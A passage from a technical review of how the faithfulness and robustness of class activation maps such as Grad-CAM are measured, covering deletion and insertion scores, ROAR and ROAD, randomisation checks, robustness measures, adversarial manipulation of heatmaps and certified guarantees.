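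Suppose an image has four patches. With all of them hidden, the network's confidence in "dog" is 0.2. Showing the top left patch adds 0.4, the top right adds 0.3, the bottom left adds nothing, and the bottom right, which contains a cat, subtracts 0.1. The confidence for the full image is therefore 0.8. A heatmap gives the patches the values 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, in the same order.

| Step | Patch | Confidence after deleting it | Confidence after inserting it |
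|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Top right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Bottom left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Bottom right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The deletion score is 0.2 and the insertion score 0.8. A map with the opposite ranking would get 0.65 and 0.35.

Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. A map with the values 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would look almost uniformly bright but get the same scores as a high-contrast map with the same order. Schinagl and colleagues use this by training a second network to produce orders that score well on both. They train it on whole regions, partly to avoid single-pixel shortcuts. A good score is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method optimises that score directly.

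### Keeping only the highlighted region

Average Drop and Average Increase, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed for Grad-CAM++, alter each image only once. The test multiplies the image by its heatmap, so that the dark regions of the map disappear, and compares the network's confidence before ($y_i$) and after ($o_i$). Over $n$ images,

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\max(0,\,y_i-o_i)}{y_i},\qquad \mathrm{AI}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\,o_i>y_i\,],$$

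where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the heatmap leaves the top left patch unchanged and dims the top right one by half. If a patch's effect shrinks in proportion to its brightness, confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.75, a drop of 6.25%. Suppose that in a second image confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.6. That rise counts as a drop of zero, so the Average Drop over the two images is about 3.1%. The Average Increase is 50%, because confidence rose in one of the two.

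A map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect Average Drop of zero, because multiplying by 1 leaves the image unchanged. Its Average Increase is also zero, but a tiny change to the map raises it. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, set the top left pixel to zero and left the rest at 1. They called this map Fake-CAM and tested it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50, in percent.

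| Score | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | 0.38 | 32.99 | 12.82 | 8.61 |
| Average Increase | 47.54 | 24.27 | 40.63 | 46.00 |
| Deletion | 38.06 | 17.49 | 14.10 | 13.33 |
| Insertion | 38.72 | 48.48 | 53.51 | 54.16 |
| Coherency | 100.00 | 82.80 | 97.84 | 98.12 |
| Complexity | 100.00 | 22.24 | 43.99 | 42.05 |
| ADCC | 0.01 | 75.27 | 75.86 | 78.14 |

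Fake-CAM has the best Average Drop and Average Increase, although it uses the same map for every network and image. The map hides only one corner of the image, which raises confidence at least slightly in almost half the images, and Average Increase counts a slight rise as much as a large one. However, Fake-CAM scores poorly on the deletion and insertion metrics.

Average Drop can also mislead when all the methods are real. Grad-CAM's maps were about half as bright overall as those of Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, so they hid more of the picture. Some of Grad-CAM's larger drop may be due to this.

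Poppi and colleagues therefore proposed a combined score, ADCC, with three parts. Coherency measures whether the map stays the same when the method explains the masked image instead of the original. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the overall brightness of the map, which should be low. The third part is Average Drop. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, after reversing the two that should be low:

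$$\mathrm{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Average\ Drop}}\right)^{-1}.$$

The four-patch map has a Complexity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.4 and a drop of 0.0625. With a Coherency of 0.9, its ADCC would be 0.78. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero whenever one of its parts is. One of those parts is 1 − Complexity, so Fake-CAM's Complexity of 100% brings its ADCC close to zero.

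It is still easy to get a high ADCC with a meaningless map. Nieradzik and colleagues object that an empty map has ideal Complexity and that a meaningless map can have high Coherency. For instance, a method could draw the same bright disc in the middle of every image. Its Coherency would be perfect because the map never changes. If the disc covered 30% of the image and the Average Drop were 20%, ADCC would be about 82%, higher than the score of any real method in the table.

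The combined score, ADCC, also depends on how much weight small maps get. On another network, ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM beat Score-CAM on ADCC, 76.09% to 75.38%, because its lower Complexity offset its worse Average Drop (28.06% against 7.20%).

### When the mask causes the drop

A network is usually trained only on whole photographs, with no regions blacked out. If its confidence falls when a region is masked, the cause may be the missing evidence or the masked image's difference from the training images. This is the main objection to all four scores.

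In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class was therefore still present, and the original networks failed mainly because such images were unfamiliar to them.

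A bad ranking of features can look good because a model's accuracy may fall simply when the altered images are unfamiliar to it. Hooker and colleagues created artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. The accuracy of a model they did not retrain still fell quickly. When they retrained the model at each stage, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

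Nieradzik and colleagues looked for the same problem in heatmaps, using two control maps that ignore the network. One was random noise and the other came from an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture. A sound score should rank the noise last, behind every real method. Across 15 combinations of dataset and network, the deletion score ranked it last only twice. The insertion score did so 11 times when it started from a black image and 12 times when it started from a blurred one. On average, the noise had a slightly better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better).

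### Retraining the network: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network on altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), the researcher replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour, in both training and test images, and trains a new network from scratch. The more accuracy falls as the share of replaced pixels grows, the better the method is at finding informative pixels. Kim and colleagues later applied this test to gradients.

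When the models were retrained after pixels were removed, plain gradients and two related methods did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets and at every share of removed pixels. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work. Kim and colleagues' result for gradients is consistent with this. All these rankings used gradients at the pixels, so they provide little evidence about Grad-CAM.

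Retraining takes too much computation for most researchers. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered versions of their datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. For this reason, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) restricts its ROAR test to the small images of CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in that test.

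More fundamentally, ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network from the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the related problem of redundancy. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on the laterality label in the corner of an X-ray. A faithful map marks the label, and ROAR erases it. The retrained network may recognise the hospital from other features of the image and stay just as accurate, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

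ROAR can also give a good score to a map that contains no information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with a two-pixel image in which the first pixel determines the label and the second is irrelevant. A rule that always marks the first pixel uses no information about the network, yet it gets a better ROAR score than a map that shows what the network relies on, because that map will sometimes mark the second pixel.

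In practice, ROAR gives blurry maps better scores. Song and colleagues blurred the finished maps of several methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet one type improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can compensate for scattered gaps but not for a large hole. When half the pixels of bird photographs were removed at random, a retrained network was still 71% accurate, compared with 28% when half of each photograph was removed as a single random rectangle.

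Smoothness matters in any comparison between class activation maps and pixel-level methods, because class activation maps are enlarged from a small grid and so come out smooth. In Song and colleagues' tests, blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. Smoothness may also explain Grad-CAM's good ROAR result on CIFAR-10, since smoothing the maps of a competing method that had scored slightly worse closed the gap.

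### Blending the gaps: ROAD

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR. The shape of the mask can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map leads ROAR to erase the object, but the retrained network can still infer the side from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks without any pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

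Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), tries to hide the gaps. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\sum_{\text{direct}}x+\tfrac1{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}}x+\text{noise}.$$

The first sum covers the pixels above, below, left and right, and the second covers the diagonal neighbours. If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Rong and colleagues omit the retraining because the filled images look more natural. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

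ROAD also makes the rankings of methods more consistent. A method should rank similarly whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first. Without retraining, the rank correlation between the two removal orders was 0.01 with a fixed replacement colour and 0.58 with blended replacement. Blended replacement also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first.

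However, some inconsistencies remained, and the tests covered only eight pixel-level methods. With a class activation map, the removed pixels usually form a large connected region. Most of them have no remaining neighbours from which to estimate their values, so the filling is likely to be smooth and blurred. ROAD also still favours blurry maps. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the two types of blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons.

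Nieradzik and colleagues change every pixel by one brightness level out of 255 instead of removing pixels. They make each change in the direction that most reduces the network's confidence, then undo the changes in the order given by the map. The faster confidence recovers, the better the map scores. The random noise scored lowest in all 15 combinations.

This score is also biased, because the changes it tests are so small that each pixel's effect is roughly proportional to the size of its gradient. Ranking pixels by gradient is therefore close to the best possible strategy. As expected, SmoothGrad came first and plain gradients second on all three datasets. Because the score measures sensitivity to tiny changes, it can miss saturated features. Its results also contradict those of the retraining tests.

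### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that alters the network instead of the image. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace those weights. They randomised all the layers, either at once or cumulatively, and also randomised single layers while keeping the rest. They then measured how similar the new maps were to the old ones. A second check compares maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

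*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed much the same whatever the network had learned. Guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients at every ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM.

Passing the randomisation check only shows that the map depends on the network's weights. If someone reversed the sign of every Grad-CAM weight, the map would mark the evidence against the class, but randomising the network would change it just as much. In the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps highlighted a strip of the image that the network could not use, and those maps also depended on the network's weights.

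Failing the test is not conclusive either, because the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much the choice of mask affects the ranking of methods on a medical task. They used 1,022 scans, with 792 for training a classifier, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Each scan shows one breast and is labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The classifier is a vision transformer, which cuts each slice of the scan into patches and lets the patches exchange information through attention.

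The study compares seven methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the attention weights. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM treat the patches like the cells of a feature map. Only the five gradient-based methods produce a separate map for each class.

Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The black and white values were outside the range of any test scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes a patch from the exchange of information, so the network computes its answer as if the patch did not exist. The table gives the deletion scores, averaged over the three classes.

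| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The same Grad-CAM maps on the same network give different results depending on how patches are hidden. With black patches, Grad-CAM is barely distinguishable from a random order. Its 95% interval is 0.338 to 0.356, and the random control's is 0.348 to 0.363. With attention masking, Grad-CAM is clearly better than chance, with an interval of 0.314 to 0.358 compared with 0.479 to 0.546 for the random control.

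The scores in the black column are all close to one third, probably because a few black patches were enough to make the network give the same answer for every scan. Its probabilities for the three classes would still add up to 1, so their average would be one third. Filling patches with the scan's own lowest intensity separates Grad-CAM from chance almost as well as attention masking does, which suggests that the extreme pixel values caused much of the problem.

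On deletion, the ranking of the two best methods depends on how patches are removed. Gradient Attention Rollout leads narrowly with black patches, and Grad-CAM leads narrowly with white patches and with the lowest intensity. They tie with attention masking, although Gradient Attention Rollout is slightly ahead over the first 30% of the deletion. On insertion, Grad-CAM scores highest, at 0.637, against 0.505 for the random order. HiResCAM trails on deletion, and its proof of exactness does not apply because this network has more than a single linear layer after the patches.

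Poolpol and colleagues also point out that comparing class-specific maps with attention maps is unfair, because a deletion test tracks confidence in one class and an attention map has no information about that class. They therefore made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging the maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of any class-agnostic method, while Last-layer Attention scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to come from class information, though the use of absolute gradients may also have worsened its score. Using class information is legitimate when the goal is to explain why the network predicted "malignant".

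The classifier was right in only 57% of the test cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should reflect a model's reasoning whether or not the model is accurate, which follows from the definition of faithfulness. But they accept that the ranking may not hold for stronger models, and they tested only one task and one architecture.

### Reading a score against its control

The plant-disease study *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) shows why a faithfulness score means little without a control. Its network classifies photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants with 99.52% accuracy. On 200 test images, Grad-CAM had an insertion score of 0.932 and Grad-CAM++ 0.925, but restoring the image in a random order scored 0.902. The insertion test started from blurred images, and the network's accuracy stayed above 90% at the first four of five blur strengths, so even a bad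 map was likely to score high.

Deleting pixels in random order beat both methods on the deletion metric, scoring 0.225 against 0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.340 for Grad-CAM++ (lower is better). Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame, so plenty of evidence remains after the map's brightest region is removed. They consider insertion and Average Drop more informative for such images. This is plausible, but random deletion also scatters foreign pixels over the whole leaf, and this network is sensitive to noise. Its accuracy fell to about 20% under the strongest added noise. The Grad-CAM maps nevertheless passed a weight-randomisation check.

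If the deletion and insertion tests use the same reference image, their random scores should be nearly equal, because deleting a random 30% of the pixels leaves the same kind of picture as inserting a random 70%. The two scores were 0.512 and 0.505 in the breast MRI study but 0.225 and 0.902 in the plant study, which suggests that the plant study used a different reference image for each test.

A credible comparison therefore includes a random control for every score. For class activation maps, the control should be random values on the same coarse grid, enlarged in the same way, so that it has the same texture as the maps. The comparison should also include results from several ways of removing pixels, even if those results disagree. Without retraining, this takes little compute. Removing 5% of the pixels at a time, as in the breast MRI study, takes about 20 forward passes per deletion curve.

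Faithfulness scores need confidence intervals, preferably for the difference between two methods' scores on the same images. Some images are easier than others for every method, and this variation widens the interval for each method's score but largely cancels out in the difference.

A class-switch test checks whether a map is specific to the class it is meant to explain. The researcher makes one map for "malignant" and one for "benign" from the same scan, then deletes patches of the scan in the order each map ranks them, recording the "malignant" score in both runs. The score should fall faster with the "malignant" map. If the two maps are nearly identical, the method may be insensitive to the class, or the network may be using the same lesion to decide between the two diagnoses.

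## How robustness is measured

To test robustness, a researcher disturbs something, makes the map again and compares the two maps, rather than measuring the change in the network's confidence. The result depends so much on what the researcher disturbs and how they compare the maps that calling a method "robust" means little without stating both.

### What to disturb

Most tests add random noise to the image, blur it or compress it. Cameras, scanners and file formats cause similar damage, so these tests give an idea of how much a map varies in ordinary use. They do not show why it varies, because noise in the image can alter the feature maps, the gradient or both.

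An adversarial test searches for the small change to the image that alters the map most. It measures the worst case, which random noise is very unlikely to produce. If the search finds no small change that alters the map substantially, a better search might still find one.

A researcher can also add noise to the gradient instead of the image, as He and colleagues do to test CF-CAM. The feature maps then stay fixed, so any change in the heatmap comes from the weights. This test shows how robust a weighting rule is to noisy gradients, but not whether the network ever produces such gradients.

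A good result on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, removing all the added gradient noise would not help with ResNet-50 maps that change when the image is blurred, because that change comes from the feature maps.

Results may not carry over between kinds of map either. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial images, which makes their predictions harder to change. The adversarially trained networks' pixel-level gradient maps located objects significantly better, but their CAM and Grad-CAM maps did not. The study tested localisation, but a remedy for unstable pixel-level maps could likewise fail to help class activation maps.

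### Four ways to compare two maps

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE). For two maps $M$ and $M'$ with $N$ pixels,

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(M_i-M'_i)^2.$$

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the two maps in small windows and averages the results. If the maps have means $\mu$ and $\mu'$, variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ and covariance $s$ in a window, its value there is

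$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu\mu'+c_1)(2s+c_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1)(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1.

The stability ratio divides the change in the map by the change in the image. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trace it to a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. If $M(x)$ is the map for image $x$, the ratio is

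$$S=\max_{x'}\frac{\|M(x)-M(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The double bars stand for the size of a difference, such as the sum of absolute differences over all pixels. The maximum covers disturbed images $x'$ that are close to $x$ and that the network puts in the same class as $x$. A low ratio means the map is stable.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) ignores the values and compares only the order of the regions. Let $T_d$ and $T'_d$ be the sets of the $d$ brightest regions in the two maps. Then

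$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|T_d\cap T'_d|}{d}.$$

The fraction is the share of regions common to both sets, and $p$ controls how quickly the weight falls down the list. With $p=0.9$, comparisons of the top ten regions or fewer carry 65% of the weight.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same maps. Suppose a map gives four regions the values 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. One disturbance changes them to 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 (the "faded" map), and another to 0.9, 1, 0.7 and 0.8 (the "swapped" map). The table compares both with the original map. SSIM is calculated over the four regions as one window, without the small constants. Each disturbed image is assumed to be at a distance of 2 from the original image, and RBO is scaled so that identical rankings get 1.

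| Measure | Better when | Faded map | Swapped map |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | low | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| SSIM | high | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Stability ratio | low | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| RBO | high | 1 | 0.63 |

The swapped map is more stable by three of the measures and less stable by RBO. It would look almost the same as the original, while the faded map would show one bright region instead of four. But someone who only wants to know which region matters most would find that it had changed in the swapped map and not in the faded one.

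The same conflict can occur with real maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly raised or lowered every pixel of ImageNet photographs by 8 brightness levels. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the saliency maps stayed in the top 1,000, although the maps' overall shape did not change substantially. The shift in the maps' centre of mass matched the visible change better than the top-1,000 overlap did.

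### Six methods under noise

*Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, August 2025) is one of the larger comparisons. It covers Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM, XGrad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM. Eigen-CAM shows the main pattern in the feature maps (their first principal component), regardless of the class. The networks were ResNet-50, VGG19, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer (ViT).

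The robustness test used 1,000 images from each of five datasets: ImageNet, Caltech (objects from 101 categories), Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds), Dogs vs. Cats, and a melanoma dataset of skin photographs in seven diagnostic categories. The images were disturbed in eight ways: four types of noise (Gaussian, salt-and-pepper, Poisson and speckle), two types of blur (Gaussian and motion), JPEG compression, and adversarial attacks on the network's answer.

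A segmentation program first divides each image into regions. The researchers rank the regions by their average brightness in the heatmap, before and after the disturbance, and compare the two rankings by RBO with $p=0.9$. The final score is

$$\text{robustness}=\text{consistency}\times\text{responsiveness}.$$

Consistency is the median RBO over the images whose predicted class stays the same. Responsiveness measures how well the RBO indicates whether the predicted class changed. It is the area under the curve (AUC) of a simple classifier that uses only the RBO, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The idea is sensible because a map should change when the predicted class changes and otherwise stay the same.

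The table shows the ImageNet scores, averaged over the eight disturbances.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | InceptionV3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.416 | 0.420 | 0.422 | 0.461 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.406 |
| HiResCAM | 0.341 | 0.347 | 0.349 | 0.364 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.242 | 0.257 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.214 | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.236 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.215 | 0.218 | 0.222 | 0.236 |

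The top four methods come in this order in all 160 combinations of network, dataset and disturbance. Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM share the last two places. The transformer has the highest averages and the widest spread, which Sarkar and colleagues interpret as a sign of less stable maps. On ResNet-50, scores for melanoma images are close to those for everyday photographs (under Gaussian noise, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.431 on melanoma images and 0.419 on ImageNet).

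Eigen-CAM scores highest by a wide margin at the lowest noise level. On ResNet-50 under weak Gaussian noise, it scores 0.650, compared with 0.435 for Grad-CAM++, but its score falls to 0.215 under medium noise. Sarkar and colleagues explain that weak noise rarely changes the predicted class, so the score depends mostly on consistency, while stronger noise lowers the score of a method whose maps do not respond to the class.

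The study calculates robustness scores with three measures of rank similarity (RBO, Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ) and uses Kendall's W to test whether the three rank the six methods alike. W runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the reported W is 0.97 for Gaussian blur and 1.0 for motion blur and adversarial attacks, which shows that the choice of rank measure hardly matters. This test does not establish that one method is better than another. The gap between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM, for example, is about 0.045 on ResNet-50, while the reported spreads are mostly between 0.03 and 0.06, and the study does not test such gaps.

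The published rankings also do not match the published scores. They put HiResCAM second and Grad-CAM third, although Grad-CAM scores higher under all three measures and all three disturbances. Ranking the methods by their scores instead gives W values of 0.94, 0.97 and 0.94, so agreement is still high.

More seriously, the score fails a simple control. A method that drew the same bright disc on every image would always have an RBO of 1, and so a consistency of 1. Its RBO could not be used to detect class changes, so its responsiveness would be 0.5. The product, 0.5, is higher than any method scored in any of the 160 combinations. The score was meant to penalize maps that never change, but such maps lose at most half of the maximum score.

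The same arithmetic casts doubt on the explanation for Eigen-CAM. A fall in responsiveness from 1 to 0.5, the largest possible unless the classifier did worse than guessing, would reduce the score from 0.650 to 0.325, not to 0.215. Eigen-CAM's consistency must therefore have fallen too, to 0.43 or less, although Sarkar and colleagues describe its maps as almost invariant under noise.

Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM should have the same score as each other on ResNet-50, and also on InceptionV3. Sarkar and colleagues took the maps from the last block of each network, just before the spatial averaging, where the three methods give the same finished map. But their reported scores on ResNet-50 are 0.372, 0.341 and 0.234. Either the program computed something other than the standard formulas, or the numbers are wrong.

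Other results repeat in ways that separate measurements would not. For all six methods and all eight disturbances, the scores for medium and high strength are identical. Poisson noise has no adjustable strength in this study, yet Eigen-CAM scores 0.755 at "low" and 0.220 at "medium". A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images has the same 48 average scores as the ordinary ResNet-50, to three decimals. With a different segmentation program, each of the 48 scores is exactly 0.001 lower. These may be copying errors, but the ranking needs independent replication before anyone uses it to choose a method.

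The melanoma result has another weakness. All four networks used weights trained on ImageNet, which has no classes for skin diseases, and Sarkar and colleagues report no further training on skin images. The maps therefore explain why a network classified a photograph of a mole as some everyday object. To provide evidence about melanoma classifiers, the noise test would have to use a network trained to diagnose melanoma.

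Sarkar and colleagues prefer RBO to the stability ratio because the ratio sometimes fell when the map visibly changed more. For one photograph from Dogs vs. Cats, a slight change in the map gave an RBO of 0.779 and a ratio of 0.289. A larger change lowered the RBO to 0.502, as it should, but it also lowered the ratio to 0.237, when the ratio should have risen. However, these examples compare different noise levels, and the ratio measures change per unit of noise. If the noise triples while the change in the map doubles, the ratio falls by a third. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to the total change, but it is not necessarily wrong.

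### Changes chosen to alter the map

Random noise understates how much a small change to an image can alter its map. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small changes to the image that would alter the map as much as possible without altering the predicted class. On 512 ImageNet photographs, these changes disrupted the maps far more than random noise of the same size. In one example, the network still recognised a lorry, but the bright area of the map moved to a cloud above it.

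Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their maps resembled ones chosen in advance. For example, a barely visible change to a picture of a dog could give it the heatmap of a cat picture. This worked with six explanation methods on VGG16, and in further checks on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. The predicted classes stayed the same, and the network's output typically changed by around 0.001. The new maps closely resembled the chosen ones by SSIM, MSE and correlation.

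Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. All the images with the same class score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. On a flat surface, the gradient points the same way everywhere. On a sharply curved one, a short step along the surface leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient. For a network with smooth activation functions, they prove that

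$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q),$$

where $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d(p,q)$ is the distance between two nearby images along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature there. A ReLU network has kinks where units switch, and the curvature at a kink is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function while computing the explanation.

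Neither paper tested class activation maps, and the argument applies to them only partly. In a CAM architecture, changing the image cannot change the direction of the gradient at the last layer, but an attacker can still alter the heatmap by changing the feature maps.

Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, tested how adversarial changes to an image affect the map that the original CAM method produces for a small traffic-sign classifier. For a picture of a "no entry" sign, they tracked the 15 brightest cells of the map. An adversarial change of up to 0.002 per pixel displaced one of these cells, and a change of up to 0.07 displaced 12.

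### What a certificate guarantees

Even if one attack fails, another might succeed, so Gu and colleagues also calculate a guarantee, which they call CORGI. For a given image, CORGI gives a radius $r$ such that the same $k$ cells remain the brightest as long as no pixel changes by more than $r$.

An existing algorithm first works out the lowest and highest value that each cell of each feature map can take within a given radius. If these limits are $l^k_{ij}$ and $u^k_{ij}$, the lowest possible value of the heatmap at $(i,j)$ is at least

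$$L_{ij}=\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k\,l^k_{ij}+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}w_k\,u^k_{ij}.$$

Swapping $l$ and $u$ gives an upper limit, $U_{ij}$. If the smallest $L$ among the brightest cells is at least as large as the largest $U$ among the others, no allowed change can push a cell out of the top group. The algorithm repeats this check to find the largest radius that passes. The calculation is possible because the weights $w_k$ in a CAM architecture are fixed, so only the feature maps need limits.

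The guarantee covers which cells are brightest, but not their order or values. It is not evidence of faithfulness, and it does not ensure that the network predicts the same class, although Gu and colleagues can combine it with a separate guarantee for the predicted class.

The certified radii are also very small. For the "no entry" sign, $r$ was 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness level in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the certificate for that sign does not cover even the smallest possible change to such an image. Across 200 images of two kinds of sign, the smallest successful attack was typically about five times the certified radius, after the researchers excluded nine images with an unusually large gap.

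The calculation took about a minute per image, even though the network had only four convolutional layers and the images were 48×48 pixels. Gu and colleagues did not extend the certificate to Grad-CAM. It would hold for Grad-CAM in a CAM architecture, where CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map, but in other networks the weights would need limits as well.

In some newer guarantees, "stability" refers to whether the prediction changes, not whether the map would look the same for a slightly different image. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is a set of selected features, and it is stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the prediction. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) notes that selecting every feature is trivially stable by a similar definition, just as a uniform grey map is trivially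 robust.

### When a map ought to change

Suppose the lung contributes 3 points to a pneumonia classifier's score and the laterality label contributes 1. After a little noise is added, the lung contributes 1 point and the label 3. The score is still 4 and the diagnosis is unchanged, but the brightest part of a faithful map must move from the lung to the label. This shift would make the method appear less robust under every measure described above, even though it reveals a serious fault in the classifier.

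Ghorbani and colleagues recognise in their discussion that a saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at one image, so it can be correct for both the original and the disturbed version. If the two maps are very different, the network is the fragile part.

Agarwal and colleagues make a similar objection to the stability ratio. It assumes that a model behaves in the same way on similar inputs, and they show a small network for which this is false. The network gave the same class to all the slightly disturbed points, but its internal values for some of them looked more like those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose dividing the change in the explanation by the change inside the network instead:

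$$\mathrm{RRS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|}{\left\|\dfrac{h(x)-h(x')}{h(x)}\right\|}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the values in a hidden layer, the fractions are relative changes, and a small minimum on the denominator prevents division by zero. With this measure, an explanation can change a lot without being counted as unstable if the network's internal values also change a lot. Another version divides by the change in the class scores, which helps less in the pneumonia example because the score does not change.

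These measures were tested on tables of data about credit, bail and income, not on images. They would need adjusting for class activation maps, because ReLU sets many cells to exactly zero and a relative change from zero is undefined.

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, expect similar maps only when both the image and the network's output are similar. This condition is stricter than requiring the same class, but the pneumonia example would still meet it. They measure instability by how much each pixel's value in the map varies across noisy copies of the image. They also calculate deletion and insertion scores over noisy copies, so that a method cannot do well through stability alone.

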